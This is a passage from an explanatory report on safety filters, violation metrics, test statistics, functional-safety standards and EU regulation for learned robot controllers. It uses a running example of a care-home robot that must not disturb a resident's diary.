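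Conformal prediction can also set the limit for private objects. Suppose engineers collect the classifier's privacy scores for 199 private objects and let the robot move an object only if its score is lower than all 199. If the next private object is exchangeable with those, the probability that it will pass as movable is at most one in 200, averaged over calibration sets. The calculation doesn't bound how often the robot needlessly refuses to move an object, and it doesn't cover a letter the camera missed because it was under the newspaper.

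### Another look, or a question

The robot can also collect more information before it acts. If it misses 2 per cent of private objects from each of two views, and the misses are independent, it will miss only 0.04 per cent from both. In practice the improvement will be smaller, because the robot can miss an object from both views for the same reason, such as a private notebook's plain cover. Another view helps most when something is hidden, such as the corner of the diary under the newspaper.

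Other facts have to come from people. *EgoAsk* (2026) observes that vision-language models can't reliably infer from an object's appearance what it means to a particular person. Its users wear smart glasses, and when the system finds a gap in its knowledge that could affect a later task, it asks the wearer and stores the answer for the robot. *Bring My Cup! Personalizing Vision-Language-Action Models with Visual Attentive Prompting* (2025) lets a robot pick out a personal object among similar ones without retraining, after someone has registered the object with a few photographs.

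A resident could register the diary in this way. The robot would then only have to judge whether a notebook is the one in the photographs, which is usually easier than judging whether it is private. Registration doesn't protect a letter that arrived this morning, so the robot still needs a cautious default for unregistered papers.

### Filters that are themselves learned

AEGIS chooses its obstacle once, at the start of the task, because running a large vision-language model at every step would take too long. Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Model Already Knows*, found a faster source of information in the robot's own network. An attention head is a component that weights some parts of the input more than others. In the model π0.5, they found heads that put most of their weight on the object the robot was about to approach. Their filter, KNOWS, reads one of these heads at every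 step and treats the object with the most weight as the target and everything else as an obstacle. If no object clearly has the most weight, it treats all of them as obstacles.

The researchers added moving obstacles to SafeLIBERO and compared KNOWS with a filter that had each obstacle's exact position at the start but never updated it. The table gives the share of episodes with a collision, averaged over the four task groups.

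| Filter | Obstacle stays still | Obstacle moves |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 76% |
| Position fixed at the start | 21% | 71% |
| KNOWS | 27% | 27% |

KNOWS was far better when the obstacle moved and somewhat worse when it didn't, mainly on the longest tasks. Park and colleagues describe its barrier function as a practical safety margin rather than a formal certificate, because they simplified the condition that separates the ellipsoids. Like AEGIS, KNOWS protects only the end of the arm.

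The method has a more serious problem with privacy rules. The attention head indicates what the robot is about to approach, which may be something it isn't allowed to touch. If π0.5 reaches for the diary, KNOWS will classify the diary as the target and stop protecting it. Engineers would have to list the objects that the filter may never treat as targets, and the robot would again have to recognise those objects.

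Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, trained a single filter to enforce rules given in words, such as "avoid the milk box". It estimates a quantity from a branch of control theory called Hamilton–Jacobi reachability. Let $h(s)$ be the distance to the forbidden object in state $s$, minus the smallest distance allowed, and let $f(s,a)$ be the state that follows action $a$. The safety value is

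$$V(s) = \min\big\{h(s),\ \max_a V(f(s,a))\big\}.$$

This is the smallest clearance the robot will have from state $s$ onwards if it acts as safely as possible. A negative value means a violation is unavoidable. An exact calculation would give a safe set much like the winning region of a shield, but here a neural network estimates the value from the camera images and the wording of the rule. If the estimate for a proposed action is too low, the filter tries alternatives and picks the closest one that passes.

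The team compared a version that received exact object positions with one that used camera images, on the same 50 scenes for each task.

| Version | Grabbing: collisions | Grabbing: success | Wiping: collisions | Wiping: dirt removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 76% | 100% | 84% | 62% |
| Exact positions | 46% | 60% | 48% | 9% |
| Camera images | 46% | 40% | 72% | 6% |

Even with exact positions, the robot collided in almost half the scenes, so the learned filter, rather than the cameras, causes much of the error. Training a separate filter for each object reduced collisions in wiping to 18 per cent with exact positions, but every new rule would then need its own training. The general filter did better on a rule about order. When the robot had to stack three coloured blocks in a given sequence, it picked them up in the right order in 80 per cent of scenes with the filter, using camera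 images, and never without it.

The filter also worked to some extent for rules about objects that had not appeared in its training. In a separate grabbing test, the robot hit the named obstacle in 26 per cent of cases when the object was familiar and 52 per cent when it was new. Filters like this can cover rules that nobody has written as a formula, but Tabbara and colleagues state that theirs doesn't guarantee compliance.

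Training such a filter also requires a signal for when a rule has been broken. The team used distances from the simulator, which aren't available for a rule about spilling or toppling in a real room. They tested eleven vision-language models as a substitute, on 250 images that showed a violation and 250 that did not. The most accurate, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, recognised 56.4 per cent of the violations and wrongly reported a violation in 4.8 per cent of the other images. Two models classified every image as safe, and two others missed more than 98 per cent of the violations.

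## Testing the result and stating what it shows

Before a care home lets a robot near residents' belongings, someone has to judge how often it will break a rule, usually from a limited number of test runs. Even a perfect record leaves room for violations. If the robot breaks the rule with probability $p$ in each run, and the runs are independent, then $n$ runs are all clean with probability $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest rate that is still plausible, testers set this probability to 5 per cent:

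$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad\text{which gives}\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

This is the 95 per cent upper bound on the violation rate. If the true violation rate were higher, the tests would have had a more than 95 per cent chance of finding at least one violation.

For 1,600 episodes without a violation, the bound is about 0.19 per cent per episode. A care home that clears 60 tables a day clears 21,900 a year, so a robot with that record could still break the rule about 41 times a year. To show a rate below one violation a year, testers would need about 65,700 clearings without a violation, which would take three years at the home's pace. A single violation in the tests raises the bound from $3/n$ to about $4.7/n$.

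The formula also assumes that each run provides new information. The 1,600 episodes in SafeLIBERO are 32 scenes repeated 50 times each. If a robot behaves almost identically each time it repeats a scene, the test is worth little more than 32 runs, and the bound for new scenes is about 9 per cent. Adding scenes therefore helps more than adding repetitions. The bound applies only to scenes like those in the test, and the count starts again whenever engineers retrain the network.

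A random sample of scenes may contain few of the cases that matter most. Tsai and colleagues suggest testing in pairs of scenes that differ in one relevant detail. In their desk lamp example, the request and the positions of the lamp and pitcher stay the same, and testers vary only whether the cord can pull the pitcher. On the care-home table, the newspaper could lie beside the diary in one run and have a corner under it in the other. A robot that treats both tables alike has failed to account for how moving the newspaper can move the diary, even if the diary happens to stay put. These tests expose faults well, but they don't measure how often faults occur in everyday use, because testers chose the cases for their difficulty.

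### How the measure changes the picture

A violation rate also depends on what testers count. Suppose two robots each attempt 100 clearings of 1,000 steps. Robot A reaches past the diary in every clearing and brushes it for one step in 20 of them. Robot B usually gives up early, so it reaches past the diary in only four clearings, but in two of those it pushes the diary for 400 steps.

| Measure | Robot A | Robot B |
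|---|---|---|
| Share of steps in contact with the diary | 0.02% | 0.8% |
| Mean cost per clearing, at 1 per step of contact | 0.2 | 8 |
| Share of clearings with any contact | 20% | 2% |
| Share of reaches past the diary that end in contact | 20% | 50% |

Robot A looks 40 times better than Robot B when measured by steps or cumulative cost, but ten times worse when measured by clearings. The last row shows that Robot B's rate per clearing is low because it does so little.

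In *LIBERO-Safety*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) count violations by episode, and any violation ends the episode as a failure. Their benchmark has 75 simulated tasks, 60 of which test physical safety, for example by putting a moving obstacle or a hand holding an object in the robot's way. They trained eight VLAs on 19,664 collision-free demonstrations, and π0.5 had the highest overall success rate. In the hardest tests with hands, which used hand poses and objects absent from the demonstrations, π0.5 succeeded in 51.3 per cent of episodes and collided in 10.0 per cent. A conventional motion planner with access to exact positions succeeded in 87 per cent and never collided.

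π0.5 neither collided nor succeeded in the other 39 per cent of its episodes. Cui and colleagues found that robots often avoided the obstacle but then ran out of time, got the arm into a position it couldn't leave, or picked up the wrong object. Success and collisions can also change separately. When the team rearranged the objects in a simpler group of tasks, π0.5's success rate fell only from 58.0 to 56.3 per cent, but its collision rate rose from 2.7 to 6.3 per cent.

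Ending the episode at the first violation defines success strictly, but it hides whether the robot would have hit the hand once or ten times. The remaining 15 tasks present dangerous instructions and score a model by the share it refuses. The model RoboBrain2.0 refused 80 per cent of the openly harmful instructions and 20 per cent of the most subtle ones. A model that refused everything would score 100 per cent, so the score means little without the refusal rate for harmless instructions.

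*SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) reports both success and safety on the older LIBERO tasks. The model π0 reached its goal in 93.9 per cent of runs but stayed safe in only 77.5 per cent, so at least 16 per cent of its runs must have reached the goal while breaking a safety condition. OpenVLA reached its goal in only 69.4 per cent of runs but stayed safe in nearly the same share as π0, 77.4 per cent.

Huang, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *SafeManip*, added a measure like the one in the last row of the table above. They wrote safety rules in a version of linear temporal logic for finite runs. One rule requires the robot to hold an object steadily until releasing it, so each grasp is an occasion on which the robot can keep or break the rule. The team counted violations per run and per occasion for seven robot models. Five of these attempted 50 simulated kitchen tasks, with 50 runs per task.

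The robots broke at least one rule in 29 to 42 per cent of kitchen runs, depending on the model. The share rose from 12 per cent for the simplest tasks to 60 per cent for the longest. Compounding accounts for part of this rise, since longer tasks gave the robots more occasions to break a rule, but violations per occasion also rose, from about 0.03 to 0.075. The models ranked in the same order on both measures.

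The apparent effect of training depended on the measure. The team compared three versions of the model GR00T N1.5 trained on different data. From the least to the most capable version, task success rose from 17.8 to 54.7 per cent and violations fell by 26 per cent. The number of occasions also fell by 26 per cent, so violations per occasion showed no clear improvement, staying between 0.049 and 0.055 for all three versions.

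The program that detects violations also needs testing. Huang and colleagues ran theirs on recordings of people operating the robots, where violations should be rare. In the kitchen tasks, it flagged 0.73 per cent of the rule checks for people and 6.6 per cent for the robot models. A human reviewer agreed with all 81 violations it flagged in the human recordings from both simulators, so false alarms seem rare. There is much less evidence about missed violations, because the reviewer looked at only 19 of the checks that the program had passed. The reviewer found no errors in those 19, but the true miss rate could still be as high as about 15 per cent. The program also reads exact positions and contacts from the simulator, whereas on a physical robot it would have to rely on sensors.

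### Targets that testing cannot reach

Engineers who design emergency stops and speed limiters work to much stricter targets. Their field, functional safety, covers systems that must work correctly to keep people safe. ISO 13849 grades the safety functions of machines by performance level, from a to e. IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, uses safety integrity levels from 1 to 4. For functions that operate continuously or often, both standards limit the number of dangerous failures per hour.

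| Dangerous failures must be rarer than | Performance level | Integrity level | Clean test hours needed | Time for one robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 hours | b | 1 | 300,000 | 34 years |
| 1 in 1 million hours | d | 2 | 3 million | 342 years |
| 1 in 10 million hours | e | 3 | 30 million | 3,420 years |

If each of the 1,600 clean episodes had lasted ten minutes, they would show only that violations are rarer than one in 89 hours. A fleet of 1,000 robots could collect 3 million hours in 125 days, but only if the software stayed the same throughout and no robot failed dangerously.

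The two standards therefore rely on calculation and the design process as well as tests. Suppose a relay in an emergency stop fails dangerously once in 100 years of operation, or 1.14 times per million hours. If a self-test catches 90 per cent of these failures in time to stop the robot, 0.11 per million hours remain, which is within the range for performance level d. The full calculation also accounts for whether a second channel can take over and whether one cause could disable both channels. Manufacturers can supply the failure rate because relays are alike and mostly fail through wear, so testing 1,000 relays for a year provides roughly as much information as testing one for 1,000 years.

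Software does not wear out, but a programming error causes the same failure whenever the same conditions occur. The standards control these errors mainly by regulating how people develop the program. Engineers write down each requirement, trace it to the code that implements it, and review and test that code, with more rigour at higher levels.

A trained network fits neither approach. It has no wear rate, and nobody can trace "recognise private papers" to particular weights and review them. Two copies of the network make the same mistakes, so a second channel adds little. Verifiers can prove some claims about small networks, but someone would first have to state in numbers what makes a paper private.

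Engineers often avoid the problem by putting the safety function outside the network. For example, a laser scanner can slow the arm whenever something comes within a metre, whatever the network commands, and engineers can calculate the scanner's failure rate. This works for rules about distance and speed. But a scanner cannot tell a diary from a magazine, so the diary rule still depends on a learned component for which neither kind of argument is available.

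### Standards and law at the end of 2026

Industrial robots have their own standard, ISO 10218, with one part for manufacturers and one for the companies that install the robots. According to the trade publication OEM Magazine, the 2025 edition explicitly states functional-safety requirements that earlier editions only implied. A manufacturer who wants a learned network to perform a safety function faces the difficulties just described.

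The standard most relevant to the care home is ISO 13482, which dates from 2014. In June 2026, a second edition was awaiting formal approval at ISO, the International Organization for Standardization. The new edition covers service robots in personal and commercial use, but not in industry or medicine. It sets requirements for physical contact between people and robots, and adds information on functional safety. Its published abstract does not mention functions that learn.

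Neither of these standards fully covers humanoids. BSI, the British standards body, noted in a proposal for a new standard that ISO 10218 does not address the risks of robots that move around, while ISO 13482 does not address industrial sites. The resulting draft, ISO 25785-1, covers robots that need active control to balance and may fall if someone cuts the power. An ISO committee was reviewing the draft in June 2026. Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* dates the start of the work to July 2025 and gives a three-year timeline, so the standard may not be ready before mid-2028. It will apply only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict public access. The draft's abstract refers to other standards, such as ISO 13482, for robots used elsewhere.

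European law addresses learned safety functions, but not clearly. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, applies from January 2027 and replaces a directive from 2006. It defines a safety function as one that serves a protective measure against a risk and whose failure could increase that risk. It also allows a safety component to consist entirely of software. On a plain reading, a learned filter that keeps the arm away from residents has a safety function, but a network that only plans how to clear the table does not, even though its mistakes can hurt someone.

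A summary by the European Parliament lists six categories of product that an independent body must assess. Two of them concern machine learning:

- safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure safety functions, and
- machinery with such systems built in, if nobody has sold those systems separately.

The Regulation does not define "self-evolving", as the consultancy Cristal Standards (2025) points out. The term might cover only networks that keep learning after the sale, or also networks that adapted their weights during training and then stayed fixed. Most networks in use are fixed. A care-home robot that uses a fixed network to detect hazards would need an independent assessment on this ground under the broad reading but not the narrow one.

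The Regulation treats a digital change after the sale as a "substantial modification" if the manufacturer did not plan it and it creates or increases a risk that calls for new protective measures. A care home that retrained its robot's network on its own initiative might meet this definition.

All of this concerns the health and safety of people and, where appropriate, animals, property and the environment. The Machinery Regulation might therefore cover a robot that tears the diary, but revealing the diary's contents would fall under data protection law.

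The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, would have added detailed requirements for high-risk systems in machinery. The EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), or Digital Omnibus on AI, changed this by moving machinery to a different section of an annex to the Act. It has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Eurogip's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that, as a result of the move, the Act's technical obligations no longer apply directly to machinery, and quotes the lawmakers' aim of simplifying the rules for the sector.

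The European Commission has until August 2028 to write AI-specific safeguards into the Machinery Regulation. The safeguards could therefore come up to 19 months after the Regulation takes effect. Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, criticise this gap. Manufacturers can follow the AI Act's standards in the meantime, but Ståhl and Romani object that standards can't create protections the law does not guarantee.

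### An honest claim about the diary

Tsai and colleagues warn that passing a safety check shows only that an action satisfied one representation of the rule, with the evidence available at that moment. An honest claim about a robot therefore has to state

- the constraint that the program enforces,
- the assumptions behind any guarantee,
- the evidence for each assumption,
- the measured violation rate wherever there is no guarantee, and
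- what the robot does when an assumption fails.

In the diary example, the rule is "do not move private objects", and the constraint could be "while the robot clears the table, the registered diary moves no more than 1 cm". A safety filter keeps the whole arm and anything it holds at least 3 cm from the diary's measured position. The tabulated evidence is invented, and each percentage is a 95 per cent upper bound.

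| Assumption | Evidence | If the assumption fails |
|---|---|---|
| The robot finds the diary whenever it is on the table | It did so in all 1,500 test clearings, so it fails in at most 0.2% | A robot that cannot find the diary asks where it is before it clears anything |
| The measured position is correct to within 2 cm | It was in all 1,000 test clearings, so it fails in at most 0.3% | If two cameras disagree by more than 2 cm, the arm backs away and the robot measures again |
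| Nothing that the robot moves drags the diary along | Nothing did in 600 test clearings, so it fails in at most 0.5% | If the diary shifts, the robot sets down what it is holding and calls a care worker |
| The arm follows its commands to within 1 cm | Measurements at full speed with the heaviest permitted load | The robot stops if the joint sensors show a larger error |
| Every command to the motors passes through the filter | Inspection of the software and wiring, and failed attempts to get round the filter | A separate circuit blocks commands that the filter has not approved |

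One or more of the first three assumptions fails in at most 1 per cent of clearings, or about 219 a year. Each of the three bounds has up to a 5 per cent chance of being too low, so we can be at least 85 per cent confident that all three hold. The last two rows give no rate per clearing, and the calculation takes those assumptions as true.

A direct test could give a tighter figure, partly because a failed assumption often does no harm. For instance, the camera may misjudge the diary's position while the arm is working at the other end of the table. If the diary stayed in place in 1,600 complete clearings, the bound would be 0.19 per cent. But the direct test doesn't identify the weakest assumption or show what to test again after a change. If the care home installs new lamps, the tests in the first two rows of the table seem to need repeating, and probably those in the third, since the robot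 also needs its cameras to recognise what is touching the diary.

For unregistered private papers, the claim can include only a measured rate. If the robot moved 12 of 2,000 such papers in tests, the rate is 0.6 per cent, with an upper bound of about 1 per cent. The claim should also state that the constraint does not stop the robot's camera from capturing an open page.

When the diary does move, someone has to find out which assumption failed. Ståhl and Romani describe a forklift whose automatic brake does not react to a person. The forklift keeps no record that could show whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. The care-home robot could log the diary's measured position, the planner's commands and the filter's corrections at every step. This log can contain only numbers, so it would not break the ban on storing images from residents' rooms.
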